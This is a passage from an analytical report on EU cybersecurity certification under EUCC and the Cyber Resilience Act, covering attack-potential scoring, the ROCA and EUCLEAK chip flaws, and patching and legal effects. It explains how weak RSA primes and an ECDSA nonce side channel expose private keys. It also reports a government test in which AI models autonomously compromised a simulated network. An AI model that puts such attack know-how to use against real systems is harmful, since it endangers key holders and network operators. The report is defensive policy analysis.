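The sum is 22. Smart cards also have different thresholds. A card resists an attacker with enhanced-basic potential if the attack scores 21 to 24, one with moderate potential at 25 to 30, and one with high potential at 31 or more. The card therefore meets AVA_VAN.3, as the firewall did, although 22 points would have been enough for AVA_VAN.4 under the general table. The two tables are meant to produce comparable grades, even though their scores can't be compared directly.

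Separate scoring makes a large difference when all cards share a secret. If the attack reveals a master key, the instructions for the next attacker will already contain it, so the exploitation phase gets no points. The total falls from 22 to 13, which is too low for any grade. A vendor can avoid this by giving each card its own key.

How long an attack can take and still be worthwhile also depends on what it reveals. If a card contains only its own keys and the issuer blocks it within days of its loss, an attack that takes a week has no practical use. If the card contains a key for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. When evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly how long issuers use a generation of cards before replacing it.

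The document also sets price thresholds for equipment. Tools that cost up to EUR 10,000 generally count as standard, those up to EUR 200,000 as specialised, and more expensive ones as bespoke. Bespoke tools include high-end focused ion beams, which can cut and reconnect wires inside a chip. Prices fall and laboratories rent out machines, so ENISA expects to revise the categories from time to time.

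Evaluators have less time than a determined criminal. ENISA's guideline for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 is about three person-months of testing, after the evaluators have analysed the design for vulnerabilities. To save time, they may recover part of a key and estimate how long the rest would take. They can also use "open samples", chips on which they can run their own test software or switch off some protections. Real attackers would first have to obtain such a sample, so the evaluators add as many as nine points to the attack's score, depending on how closely the manufacturer guards the samples. They also estimate what the attack would score without an open sample, and normally use the lower result.

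The developer can challenge the evaluators' score before certification, and if they cannot agree, the certification body decides. This lets the developer correct mistakes, but it also makes the final score partly the result of a negotiation between the laboratory and its paying customer. The certification body's independence is therefore especially important when a score is close to a threshold.

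ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) sets separate rules for these devices. Its annexes cover hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys, and tachographs, which record lorry drivers' driving time.

### Two firewalls with the same level

Two hypothetical firewalls both have an EUCC certificate at level high with AVA_VAN.3. Administrators can manage each firewall through a web page, but a programming error in both products lets anyone on the internet open that page without a password. Management is the riskiest function of a firewall, since whoever controls it can let any traffic through.

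The first vendor included the web page in its security target. An evaluator who finds the error needs no special skills or equipment to exploit it, so the attack scores close to zero and the firewall fails every grade. The vendor must correct the error to get its certificate. The second vendor's security target covers only traffic filtering and updates, and it requires customers to switch off the web page and manage the firewall by cable from a locked room. The evaluators may never examine the page, and the second firewall gets its certificate with the error still in it.

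The Common Criteria methodology counts an attack as successful only if it undermines the functional requirements in the security target under the conditions of use described there. Evaluators are supposed to look for indirect attacks, such as an intruder on the web page using the error to change the filtering rules, which would defeat a function that the second vendor did include. But this attack does not work in the certified configuration, where the page is switched off. A customer who switches the page on is no longer using that configuration.

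Even identical products can get different results if their vendors describe different surroundings. Suppose an attack needs two weeks of undisturbed physical access. The evaluator can disregard it if the security target assumes a building with regular patrols, because nobody would have enough time, but counts it if the same device is meant for a roadside cabinet.

An assurance level therefore measures how deeply the evaluators examined a product, but not how much of it they examined. For a company that manages its network remotely, a firewall at level substantial may be the better choice if its target includes the web page. Its evaluators assumed a weaker attacker, but they tested the function that an attacker would probably try first.

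The EUCC regulation contains several rules against misleading customers. The certificate or the certification report must specify clearly whether the certification covers the entire product or only parts of it. The vendor must promise to advertise the product as certified only within that scope, and to sell under the certificate only products strictly identical to the certified one. But the scope does not have to appear on the label, which shows the assurance level, the AVA_VAN grade and the certificate's identification. Customers have to follow the QR code next to the label and read the documents to find out what the evaluators examined, which most consumers will probably not do.

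The regulation could also help certification bodies reject security targets that are too narrow. An evaluation must consider the risk of the product's intended use and the security functions that serve the Act's objectives. A certification body could therefore argue that the evaluation of a firewall sold for remote management must cover that function. However, the regulation lets the applicant define the security target, and a vendor can answer that the product's intended use does not include the web page.

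A narrow evaluation target is sometimes legitimate. A chip manufacturer cannot know every application customers will run on its chip, so it makes sense to certify the chip alone. The maker of a bank card can then build on that certificate and have the complete card evaluated as a "composite product", without paying for the chip's evaluation again. This works because the second team of evaluators looks for gaps in the first evaluation. ENISA reminds them that the chip's security target may have left out functions the card relies on. The buyer of a finished firewall usually has no second team to check for such gaps.

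Protection profiles are the best available remedy, because they set the same minimum requirements for all products in a category. If both firewalls had to follow a profile that covers remote management, the second vendor could not leave that function out. A profile can become outdated or omit an important function, but the same gap then affects every product that follows the profile, so experts only have to find it once.

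Large buyers can also deal with the problem in their tenders. A public authority that asks only for "EUCC high" would have to accept both firewalls. To exclude the second, it has to name a protection profile or list the functions that the target of evaluation must include.

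## What a certificate is worth once new flaws appear

EFR's smart meter gateway has held its EUCC certificate since March 2026 and can keep it for eight years. The certificate covers the version the laboratory examined before that date. It contains no information about software EFR will release next year or attacks researchers will invent in 2030.

*SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, describes two ways a certified product can come to no longer match its certified configuration. The vendor releases new software, or customers change their settings, for example by allowing an outdated encryption method for one old device and never switching it off again. Nothing on the product shows that this has happened. Patel, who used to evaluate network products at an American laboratory, suggests a command that tells administrators whether the product is still in its certified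 configuration, and some vendors already offer such a tool. It would not help when attackers learn new methods, which can make a product less secure without anyone changing it.

### Validity, monitoring and withdrawal

The European Commission's EUCC regulation limits certificates to five years unless the national certification authority approves a longer period. The gateway's eight-year certificate therefore needed BSI's approval.

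While a certificate is valid, its holder has to follow reports of vulnerabilities in the product and in the components it depends on. The certification body does the same for the products it has certified. The national authority also has to check at least 4% of certificates each year, chosen by risk. If the choice were random, a five-year certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.96⁵). For the 134 entries on ENISA's list in late November 2026, the minimum is five or six checks a year across the EU.

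A holder who learns of a possible vulnerability must record it and analyse its impact, if necessary by calculating the attack potential. The result decides what happens to the certificate:

- If an attacker of the assumed strength cannot exploit the flaw, the certificate stands and the holder keeps watching the flaw.
- If such an attacker can exploit it and the holder can fix it, the holder proposes a fix and the certification body reviews the certificate.
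- If nobody can fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

The company with the most to lose from a low score therefore calculates it first. The regulation allows a time for this appropriate to how serious and exploitable the flaw is, with no fixed deadline.

It is stricter about other breaches, such as a product that does not match its certificate. The holder then has at most 30 days to propose a remedy. The certification body can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. During a suspension, the holder has to stop advertising the product as certified and tell buyers why the certificate was suspended, leaving out details that would help attackers. A suspended certificate is still legally valid, so buyers need to check its status on ENISA's website as well as checking its expiry date.

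A review can also end with a new certificate with a different scope. This is useful if a vendor removes a function, but it can also let vendors avoid repairs. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, found vendors that had responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the certification's scope instead of fixing the flaw. They accept that this can be justified for components that nobody can update.

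### Patching a certified product

A vendor may sell a product under a certificate only if it is identical to the one certified, so even a useful patch takes the product outside its certificate. Customers who must use certified products can either install the patch and lose certification or keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers know about. According to Patel, organisations make both choices because certification procedures are slower than attackers.

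A patch needs only a maintenance report if the certification body considers it a minor change, but a re-evaluation if it considers it a major one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended EUCC, defines a major change as one that may weaken the assurance behind the certificate, and one of its examples is a change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability. The patches that customers need most urgently therefore fall into the slower category. Re-evaluating them makes sense because a hasty repair can introduce new errors, but it makes the customers' dilemma worse.

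Vendors can reduce the delay by having their patching procedure certified together with the product. The laboratory then checks in advance how the vendor develops patches and how the product installs them. Afterwards the vendor can release a patch itself, but must take one of these steps within five working days:

| What the patch does | What the vendor has to do | What happens to the certificate |
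|---|---|---|
| Changes only functions outside the target of evaluation | Report it to the certification body | Nothing |
| Makes a minor change defined in advance | Send it to the laboratory for review | The certification body decides on a new version |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Send it to the laboratory for re-evaluation, but customers can have it immediately | The certification body starts work on the updated certification |

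A patch that makes a major change to fix a newly discovered flaw whose effects aren't critical has to go through an ordinary review, so a moderately serious flaw can stay in the certified version longer than a critical one. The patch procedure is also optional, so a buyer should check in the certification report whether the product has one.

Most buyers are better off with the patched version, even if it has no certificate yet. The old version has a weakness that attackers can look up, and the evaluators' findings are still somewhat informative about the parts that the patch did not change.

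### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

In 2017, researchers found a flaw in certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon that affected keys across whole countries. The chips created keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key pair starts with two secret prime numbers, p and q. Their product N is public, and anyone who can split N into p and q can compute the private key.

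Finding large primes takes a small chip a long time, as Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains. Infineon's software library used a shortcut and only considered numbers of the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is the product of many small primes. No number of this form is divisible by any of those small primes, so the chip wastes less time on unsuitable candidates. But the formula also excludes most of the primes that a good generator could have chosen. In a presentation from November 2017, Ansper (2017) estimated that an attacker had to try about 2³⁴ (17 billion) values of a for a 2048-bit key. Each attempt took 200 milliseconds on one processor core.

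*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017), the paper that revealed the flaw, estimates that breaking a key would take less than 100 years on one core in the worst case, and half that on average. An attacker could split the work across 1,000 cores and finish in about five weeks at most. The attacker needs only the public key, not the card, and a laptop can recognise an affected key in microseconds. The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, the group at Masaryk University in Brno that announced the flaw, dates the earliest affected chips to 2012.

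Estonian citizens use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. About half the population had a card with an affected chip, according to the e-Governance Academy's *How to manage massive but theoretical ID-card security risk?*. The Czech researchers warned the government in early September 2017, shortly before local elections. On 3 November, Estonia blocked the affected cards, although nobody knew of any abuse, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

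Estonia could have learned of the problem earlier. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), an Austrian incident report reached all EU members on 20 June. The report named two signature products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian card had a French certificate and used a different certified chip that contained the same library. Following every reference from the two named products would not have led to the Estonian card. Only someone who knew that the library was at fault and searched for its version number could have found the link.

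EUCC now requires the maker of a flawed component to inform the holders of certificates that build on that component. National authorities must also share vulnerability information with each other and with ENISA. These rules would probably have helped Estonia, but a government that buys identity cards does not hold the certificate, so it still depends on somebody passing the warning on.

The library was part of what the evaluators had certified, and Patel notes that the chips' certificates claimed resistance to high attack potential, so neither a narrow target of evaluation nor a weak assumed attacker explains why they missed the flaw. A more likely explanation is that a required search for vulnerabilities can still miss an unknown one. The numbers were real primes, so ordinary checks would have accepted them. The peculiar way of choosing them is also closely related to the mathematics of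 cryptographic algorithms, which the Common Criteria methodology does not cover. Outsiders had little chance to find the flaw, because customers usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement just to see a chip's specifications, as a co-discoverer of the flaw said in The Parallax's *Trying to secure the 21st century ID card (Q&A)*.

Still, evaluators had reason to look closely at key generation. Bernstein and colleagues had already broken 184 keys from government smart cards whose makers advertised them as certified, and had traced the problem to poor random numbers. A statistical test of finished keys from Infineon's chips could have shown that they were far from random.

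### EUCLEAK and about 80 evaluations

The second case also involved Infineon's cryptographic library, but a different function. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed how to copy a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in to websites. The YubiKey proves its identity with ECDSA, a digital signature method that needs a new secret number k for each signature. With the private key d, a known value h derived from the message and a public modulus n, the device calculates a signature (r, s) in which

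s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n.

Anyone who learns k for a single signature can compute the private key: d = (s × k − h) × r⁻¹ mod n.

The time Infineon's chips took to calculate k⁻¹ varied slightly with k. Roche measured these differences with a probe that picked up the chip's electromagnetic radiation. The library multiplied k by a random number first to disguise it, but he could still recover the private key. The attack took a few minutes with the opened device and about 24 hours of computing.

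He estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the vulnerable part of the library passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and just under 30 certificate maintenances. The evaluations used AVA_VAN.4 for chips that protect computers (trusted platform modules, or TPMs) and AVA_VAN.5, the top grade, for other chips.

These were not 80 independent attempts to find the flaw, because evaluators can reuse earlier results when they renew a certificate. Roche's own list includes one chip family with seven certificates between 2015 and 2024, so evaluators may have examined the relevant calculation from scratch far fewer than 80 times. That reflects less badly on each evaluator but worse on the system, since a renewal can repeat an old oversight.

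Roche quotes a 2020 research paper in which the vulnerable calculation, the extended Euclidean algorithm, was considered safe because nobody had published an attack of this kind on it. Evaluators who worked through the known attacks would have had no particular reason to suspect it. Roche was also not limited to the roughly three person-months that ENISA suggests for testing a new chip. His project stretched over two years, with long breaks, and he gave it up in summer 2023 before returning to it in 2024.

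But evaluators also have advantages that Roche lacked. They can ask for source code and specially prepared chips. Roche had to find a similar programmable card and work out the algorithm from its radiation, so he spent much of his effort discovering details that the manufacturer could have given a laboratory.

He informed the companies and the French and German authorities on 19 April 2024. On 6 May, Yubico replaced the library in new devices with its own, a change it had already been preparing. Infineon reported a working patch on 26 July.

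EUCLEAK is much less dangerous to an ordinary user than ROCA, since an attacker needs the device itself and expensive equipment. Roche still recommends using an affected YubiKey over having none, because its main purpose is to stop fake websites from stealing logins. Under EUCC's current rules, the certificate holder would have to calculate whether such an attack falls within the attack potential that the product must resist, and the certificate would not end automatically.

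### What vulnerability records can show

Two failures are too few to show how often certified products have flaws. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, of which 1,631 were active. Their program compared each product's vendor, name and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. They checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of those matches were correct.

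The program found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, just under 7% of the total. The real share is probably higher, because many flaws never enter the database and the program misses some that do. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The rest were already public by then, but the vendor may have fixed them or left the affected function out of the certification.

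The researchers also tested whether products evaluated more strictly had fewer or less serious flaws. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if one value always falls as the other rises.

| Measure of strictness | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
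| Grade of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |

Higher grades were therefore associated with less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly with fewer. The correlation with severity was −0.34. This seems moderate, since it leaves most of the variation in severity unexplained, although Janovsky and colleagues call it strong.

Smart cards are missing from this analysis because their manufacturers rarely report flaws to the database. The program found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, one of them ROCA. The best statistical evidence about certification therefore largely leaves out the products that make up most of ENISA's list.

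Even for other products, the figures cannot show that certification makes products more secure. An operating system has far more code than a simple encryption device and will have more recorded flaws, whatever its certificate. It also attracts more researchers, who find flaws that would go unnoticed in an obscure product. Companies that can afford a demanding evaluation may already have better developers. A vendor may also have a low count because it doesn't disclose flaws. These effects work in different directions, and the study has no comparable group of uncertified products to help separate them.

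A more convincing study would compare similar products before and after some of them had to be certified, and would test them all with the same effort. It would also check whether each flaw lay inside the target of evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues counted every flaw in the product. That is closer to what a customer cares about, but it is an unfair test of the evaluators.

The study offers more direct evidence on how vendors deal with flaws after certification. The researchers read 25 maintenance updates for products with a vulnerability that had become public since certification. One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws three years after certification, although they were public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the target of evaluation,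 but gave their reasons only in an unpublished report.

### How one flaw spreads through many certificates

In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues examined how certified products depend on each other. They searched the documents of 5,394 products for references to other certificates and trained a program to tell whether each reference was to a reused component or to an earlier version of the same product. The program was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

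About 62% of smart card products reused a certified component or evaluation results from another product. In November 2023, 23% of smart cards with a valid certificate relied on ten products, all of them chips. The chip with the most dependents (77) contained the library with the ROCA flaw. In a manual check of 245 references, 69% came from products that used the whole component, so a serious flaw in the component could probably spread to them.

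Such reuse can improve security, because many products benefit when evaluators examine one chip thoroughly. But if the evaluators miss a flaw in the chip, every product that uses it may be vulnerable.

The German and Dutch schemes tried to limit this risk by requiring a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in a chain of components every 18 months. Only 1% of the Dutch smart card evaluations in the study relied on an older certificate, compared with 23% of the German ones. Some re-assessments may have been missing from the public record, so the German figure could be too high. After a component's own certificate ended, at least one product with an active certificate continued to rely on it for more than a year on average.

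### The vendor pays the laboratory

Security economists explain missed flaws by the laboratory's incentive to be lenient rather than by the difficulty of the task. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and the buyers who will rely on the certificate have no say. A laboratory that finds many problems causes its customer delay and expense, and may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor.

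The best-known example is from 2008, when Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed how to record card details and PINs from shop payment terminals that had passed security evaluations. On one model, an attacker needed only to make a small hole in the case and push a paperclip through it to reach an internal data line. Patel says the flaw was missed because nobody had thought of such a cheap attack. Writing later with Mike Bond, Murdoch and Anderson also objected that the evaluation report was kept secret from people who relied on the terminals.

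The case is weaker evidence against EUCC than it first appears. According to Drimer and his colleagues, a laboratory had evaluated the terminal under Common Criteria, but the British certification body had not reviewed the work. EUCC requires such a review for every certificate.

Benjamin Edelman found a similar problem with websites. His paper *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* reported that sites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe earned money from the sites it approved. The comparison with EUCC is limited, because no laboratory attacked these websites before they received the seal. But the study still shows that a lax certificate can be worse than none, because it attracts the sellers that buyers want to avoid.

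Supporters of the EU system can point to several safeguards. EUCC requires laboratories to be accredited. Before authorising one for level high, the national authority must also interview its evaluators and study at least one pilot evaluation. At least every five years, experts from certification bodies in other member states assess each body that issues certificates at this level. They analyse at least two of its evaluations and, for smart cards and similar specialised products, visit the laboratory and question its staff about attack methods. If the body does not correct the problems they find, the ECCG can publish a negative opinion. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the authority can have another laboratory retest the affected products.

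These checks are serious, but they catch incompetence better than moderate leniency. A laboratory can follow every procedure and still stop looking for flaws a little early. Outsiders can't repeat its tests because the methods and results are usually confidential, which is why Janovsky and colleagues recommend automating part of the tests and publishing the results.

The incentive argument helps explain narrow security targets and vague maintenance updates, because vendors benefit from not being asked further questions. It explains ROCA and EUCLEAK less well, because a public authority, Germany's BSI, certified the affected Infineon chips, and the flaws were hard even for specialists to find. A laboratory paid by the state might well have missed them too.

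### Cheap AI attackers and old ratings

Attack ratings count the human time and expertise an attack requires, so AI systems that can find and exploit weaknesses on their own could lower the ratings of attacks on already certified products.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

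The institute tested a network, not a certified product, so any conclusion about EUCC ratings is an inference. The firewall from the previous section shows how large the effect could be. Ten of the 18 points that kept it at level high came from the assumption that an expert would work on the attack for up to a month. If an AI model allowed a layman to do the same in a day, the firewall would lose all ten points and the remaining 8 would be too few for any grade, even though its code had not changed.

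Evaluators would first have to agree on how to count the model. If they treat it as expertise, any attacker who buys a subscription would count as an expert. If they treat it as equipment, it would probably be standard if anyone can buy access and specialised if only a few organisations have it. Two laboratories could score the same attack differently, so a common rule in EUCC's binding documents would be useful.

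Smart cards would probably keep more of their rating points than software that attackers can reach over the internet, because an attacker with an AI model still has to hold a probe against the chip or buy a focused ion beam. But the longest phase of Roche's work was reconstructing an algorithm from measurements, and AI seems well suited to this kind of analysis.

Laboratories can use the same models to find flaws before they approve a product. This could make new certificates more valuable than before, especially if testing becomes cheap enough to repeat after every patch. A certificate from 2024 would not benefit unless somebody evaluated the product again.

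Under EUCC, if the threats to an unchanged product have changed, the laboratory that evaluated it can re-assess it, focusing on the vulnerability analysis. Under the European Commission's 2025 amendment, a successful re-assessment confirms or extends the certificate. If the product fails, the certification body has to withdraw the certificate, though it can issue a new one with a different scope.

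The procedure's weakness is that someone has to choose to start it. A vendor that expects a worse score has little reason to request a re-assessment. The certification body can begin a review for "other justified reasons", but the regulation does not require one when attackers become more capable. A better AI model could also affect hundreds of certificates at once, and Europe has few laboratories that could re-assess them. A fixed interval, like the 18 months that Germany and the Netherlands set for components, would spread out the work and take the decision away from the vendor. Under the EUCC regulation, EFR's gateway can keep its certificate until 2034 without a scheduled re-assessment.

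## Voluntary certificates, mandatory certificates and proof of legal compliance

EUCC is voluntary, but Germany requires a certificate for smart meter gateways, so EFR could hardly have sold its gateway there without one. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026), the proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 would still leave it to other EU and national laws to make certification mandatory. A certificate's legal effect would therefore depend largely on those laws.

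### Four legal effects

| Effect | Main provision | What a company loses without a certificate | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market signal | Cybersecurity Act | Customers who prefer certified products | EUCC, since February 2025 |
| Condition of public procurement | Directive 2014/24/EU | A particular public contract | At the discretion of each public buyer |
| Presumption of conformity | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 27 | An easier way to prove compliance | Little practical use before December 2027 |
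| Condition of sale | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 8; NIS2 Directive, Article 24 | The market, or part of it | National rules, such as Germany's for gateways; the Commission does not appear to have used its own powers |

A certificate is purely a market signal if buyers are free to ignore it. Such certificates are probably less common than the word "voluntary" suggests, because most EUCC certificates are for products, such as smart cards, whose buyers often insist on certification.

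In public procurement, an authority can ask for a certificate as proof that a product meets the tender specifications. It must accept equivalent certificates. It must also accept other evidence if a bidder, through no fault of its own, could not obtain the certificate in time. The European Commission confirms in the preamble to its proposal that member states can use European certificates this way.

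A presumption of conformity is a legal rule under which a certificate or standard counts as proof that a legal requirement is met, unless shown otherwise. An authority that doubts a certified product then has to show where it fails. Under Article 27 of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Conformity of the product with digital elements*, the presumption applies only "in so far as" the certificate covers the law's requirements. (The AI Act contains a similar presumption for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems.)

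This limit matters for the firewall whose vendor left the remote management page out of its security target, because the Cyber Resilience Act applies to the whole product. The certificate could support a presumption of conformity for traffic filtering and updates, but the vendor would have to prove in some other way that the page is secure. A narrow target of evaluation therefore makes a certificate cheaper to obtain but less useful as legal proof.

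It is also unclear how much a manufacturer can already rely on an EUCC certificate. Article 27 appears to grant the presumption directly. But the law's preamble, in Prighter's *Recital 82*, describes a further act in which the Commission would specify how EUCC provides the presumption. That act could also exempt certified manufacturers from a separate third-party assessment of the same requirements. The Commission does not appear to have adopted such an act yet. Until it does, a manufacturer has to compare its security target with the law line by line, and the authorities may disagree with its conclusions.

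Article 8 is much stricter because it lets the Commission require a certificate at level substantial or higher for critical products, which include smart cards, hardware devices with security boxes and smart meter gateways. The Commission must first assess the effect on the market and whether member states are ready to run the scheme.

Article 24 of NIS2 applies to the customer rather than the manufacturer. Member states can require organisations in critical sectors to use certified products and services, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance* notes. The Commission can also impose this requirement on whole categories of organisations if it finds their security insufficient. A hospital under such a rule could not buy an uncertified router, even though the router would remain legal to sell.

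### The Cyber Resilience Act's timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The law enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | The rules on notifying conformity assessment bodies apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers have to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 18 November 2026 | Standards bodies publish the first supporting standard |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining obligations apply, including the security requirements for products |

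After learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. According to the legal text on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer reports through a single platform to ENISA and a national incident response team.

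These duties also apply to certified products. EUCC sets no fixed deadline for analysing a vulnerability, so the Cyber Resilience Act is stricter once an attack is under way. But the Act's duty to report a vulnerability begins only when an attacker is exploiting it. A laboratory attack such as EUCLEAK would not trigger that duty, whereas EUCC requires the certificate holder to analyse the flaw even if no criminal has used it.

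Manufacturers can also obtain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, which is often cheaper than certification. The standard published in November sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to the end of support. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that more than 30 others are in preparation. According to SC Media UK's *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward*, seventeen drafts for particular products, such as routers and connected toys, went out for consultation in August, and final versions are expected by December 2026.

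Under the first paragraph of Article 27, a standard provides the presumption only once its reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal, which happens after a standards body publishes it (the text is in Springlex's *Article 27 Presumption of conformity* (2024)). The delay between the two steps matters most for products such as smart door locks and password managers. Their manufacturers can assess their own products if they fully apply a harmonised standard, but otherwise they generally need an independent assessment. If the standards arrive late, many companies will be looking for an assessor at the same time in 2027. NASK's *EU Regulation 2024/2847* (2024), a notice from a Polish certification body, gives 11 December 2027 as the date when the law applies.

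### Certifying an organisation

The proposal would extend certification from products and services to organisations. Such a certificate would cover what the European Commission calls an organisation's "cyber posture", defined as its level of cybersecurity "with respect to the specific security requirements". In practice, this means how well the organisation manages cybersecurity risk overall. Evaluators would examine, for example, whether a company can detect an intrusion, restore its systems and control risks from its suppliers.

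The definition has almost no content until a scheme supplies the requirements. The proposal lists seven security objectives for organisations, and a scheme could cover all of them or only one. It would not need to use the levels basic, substantial and high. A customer would therefore learn very little from a phrase such as "certified cyber posture" without also knowing which requirements and which parts of the organisation the evaluators had examined.

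Unlike a chip, which stays the same after it leaves the factory, a company with a posture certificate keeps hiring people, buying software and changing suppliers. The Commission therefore wants schemes to include continuous checks that an organisation still complies.

An extension profile is a set of extra requirements added to a scheme for a particular use or law. For instance, a profile could contain the additional rules that one country has imposed under NIS2. Extension profiles do not correspond to an assurance level, so they must include a description of their purpose and the threats they address.

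These profiles are useful because NIS2 sets only minimum requirements, which member states can exceed. The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would stop member states from adding their own technical requirements where the Commission has adopted detailed security rules for a type of organisation. Such rules already exist for cloud providers and several other digital businesses, so these companies would need national profiles less than a power company would.

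### One certificate in three countries

Suppose a company runs wind farms in countries A, B and C, and the Commission has not adopted detailed rules for electricity producers. All three countries apply the same 100 basic requirements. Country B adds 12, including an annual penetration test of the control systems. Country C adds 8, of which 5 are identical to requirements in B.

If each country orders a separate audit, the auditors check 100 requirements in A, 112 in B and 108 in C, or 320 in total. With a posture certificate, one conformity assessment body checks the 100 basic requirements and the 15 different additions once, or 115 in total. The certificate then covers the basic scheme and the extension profiles for B and C. The company avoids almost two thirds of the checks but would save a smaller share of the cost, because the evaluators still have to visit wind farms in all three countries.

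The authorities could then no longer order regular or targeted security audits of the requirements the certificate covers. They would keep their other powers under NIS2, such as inspections and audits after a serious incident. The company would also remain responsible for complying with the law, so it could not use the certificate as an excuse if it stopped installing updates a month after certification.

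The European Commission's presentation to member states, *EU cybersecurity certification of cyber posture* (2026), describes this result as both demonstrating compliance and creating a presumption of conformity. The proposed amendment to NIS2 refers only to demonstrating compliance. If lawmakers also want a presumption of conformity, they should add it to the text, because the difference will matter to a company facing a fine.

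The example also assumes that national rules can be added to a common base without difficulty. If B changed its law, the certificate would not cover the new requirement until someone updated the profile and the evaluators checked it. The proposal's article on the contents of schemes does not specify who would update the profile or how quickly. National rules can also conflict. If B required the company to keep login records for a year and C required it to delete them after six months, an evaluator could certify separate arrangements for each country, but the company would lose much of the simplicity it had paid for.

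Posture certificates could eventually help show compliance with other laws. The Commission mentions the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the cybersecurity rules for cross-border electricity flows. But the GDPR currently has no provision for presuming that the holder of such a certificate complies with it.

### The case for making certification mandatory

The Commission considered making posture certification mandatory for essential entities, the organisations that NIS2 supervises most closely, taking specific risk scenarios into account (option B.3). It preferred option B.2, which keeps certification voluntary at EU level. In its explanatory memorandum, it links this choice to proportionality, the principle that EU law should not go beyond what its aims require.

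An argument for B.3 needs four premises:

1. Organisations spend too little on security because other people bear part of the damage.
2. Voluntary certification does not reach enough of the organisations that need it.
3. A legal duty to be secure is not enough without an independent check.
4. Independent bodies can carry out these checks well enough to justify the cost.

The argument that others bear part of the damage is convincing for critical sectors. When an attack shuts down a power company, the company loses some revenue, but its customers may lose heating, refrigeration and days of work. The argument is weaker for an office whose failure would mainly hurt its owner.

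Edelman's study of privacy seals and the products on ENISA's list both suggest that voluntary schemes attract the wrong applicants, or at least fail to attract those that need them most. But EUCC is less than two years old and covers only products. Voluntary certificates for a company's security posture might spread faster, since they would spare companies some audits.

The need for an independent check is the hardest premise to establish. NIS2 already imposes security duties, and authorities can audit essential entities without waiting for evidence of a breach. Option B.3 would have added an independent check for organisations already subject to one. Supporters can fairly reply that many authorities lack the staff to audit everyone, and that certification would make companies pay for the checks. But a government could also charge companies a fee and hire more inspectors. Mandatory certification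 is better only if private assessors find at least as many problems as public inspectors would for the same money, and nobody seems to have tested this.

Mandatory certification could even make the assessments worse. A company that needs a certificate to stay in business has more reason to look for the most lenient assessor than one that seeks a certificate voluntarily and may want to learn about its weaknesses. The previous section's concerns about vendors choosing and paying their laboratories would apply to every essential entity.

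#### Cost, capacity and small firms

Cost is a serious objection to mandatory certification of products. A French CSPN certificate costs EUR 80,000, which adds 8 cents to the cost of each device if a company makes a million, but EUR 80 if it makes a thousand. DIGITALEUROPE (2018), an association of technology companies, made a similar argument during the negotiations on the first Cybersecurity Act, warning that small companies would face costly and slow procedures before they could launch a product. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but the per-device figures support its warning about cost.

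The objection is weaker against B.3. Under the proposed changes to NIS2, most essential entities would be companies too large to count as small mid-caps, generally those with 750 or more employees. These companies can afford an audit, and many already pay for several. However, some organisations, such as providers of digital identity wallets, count as essential whatever their size.

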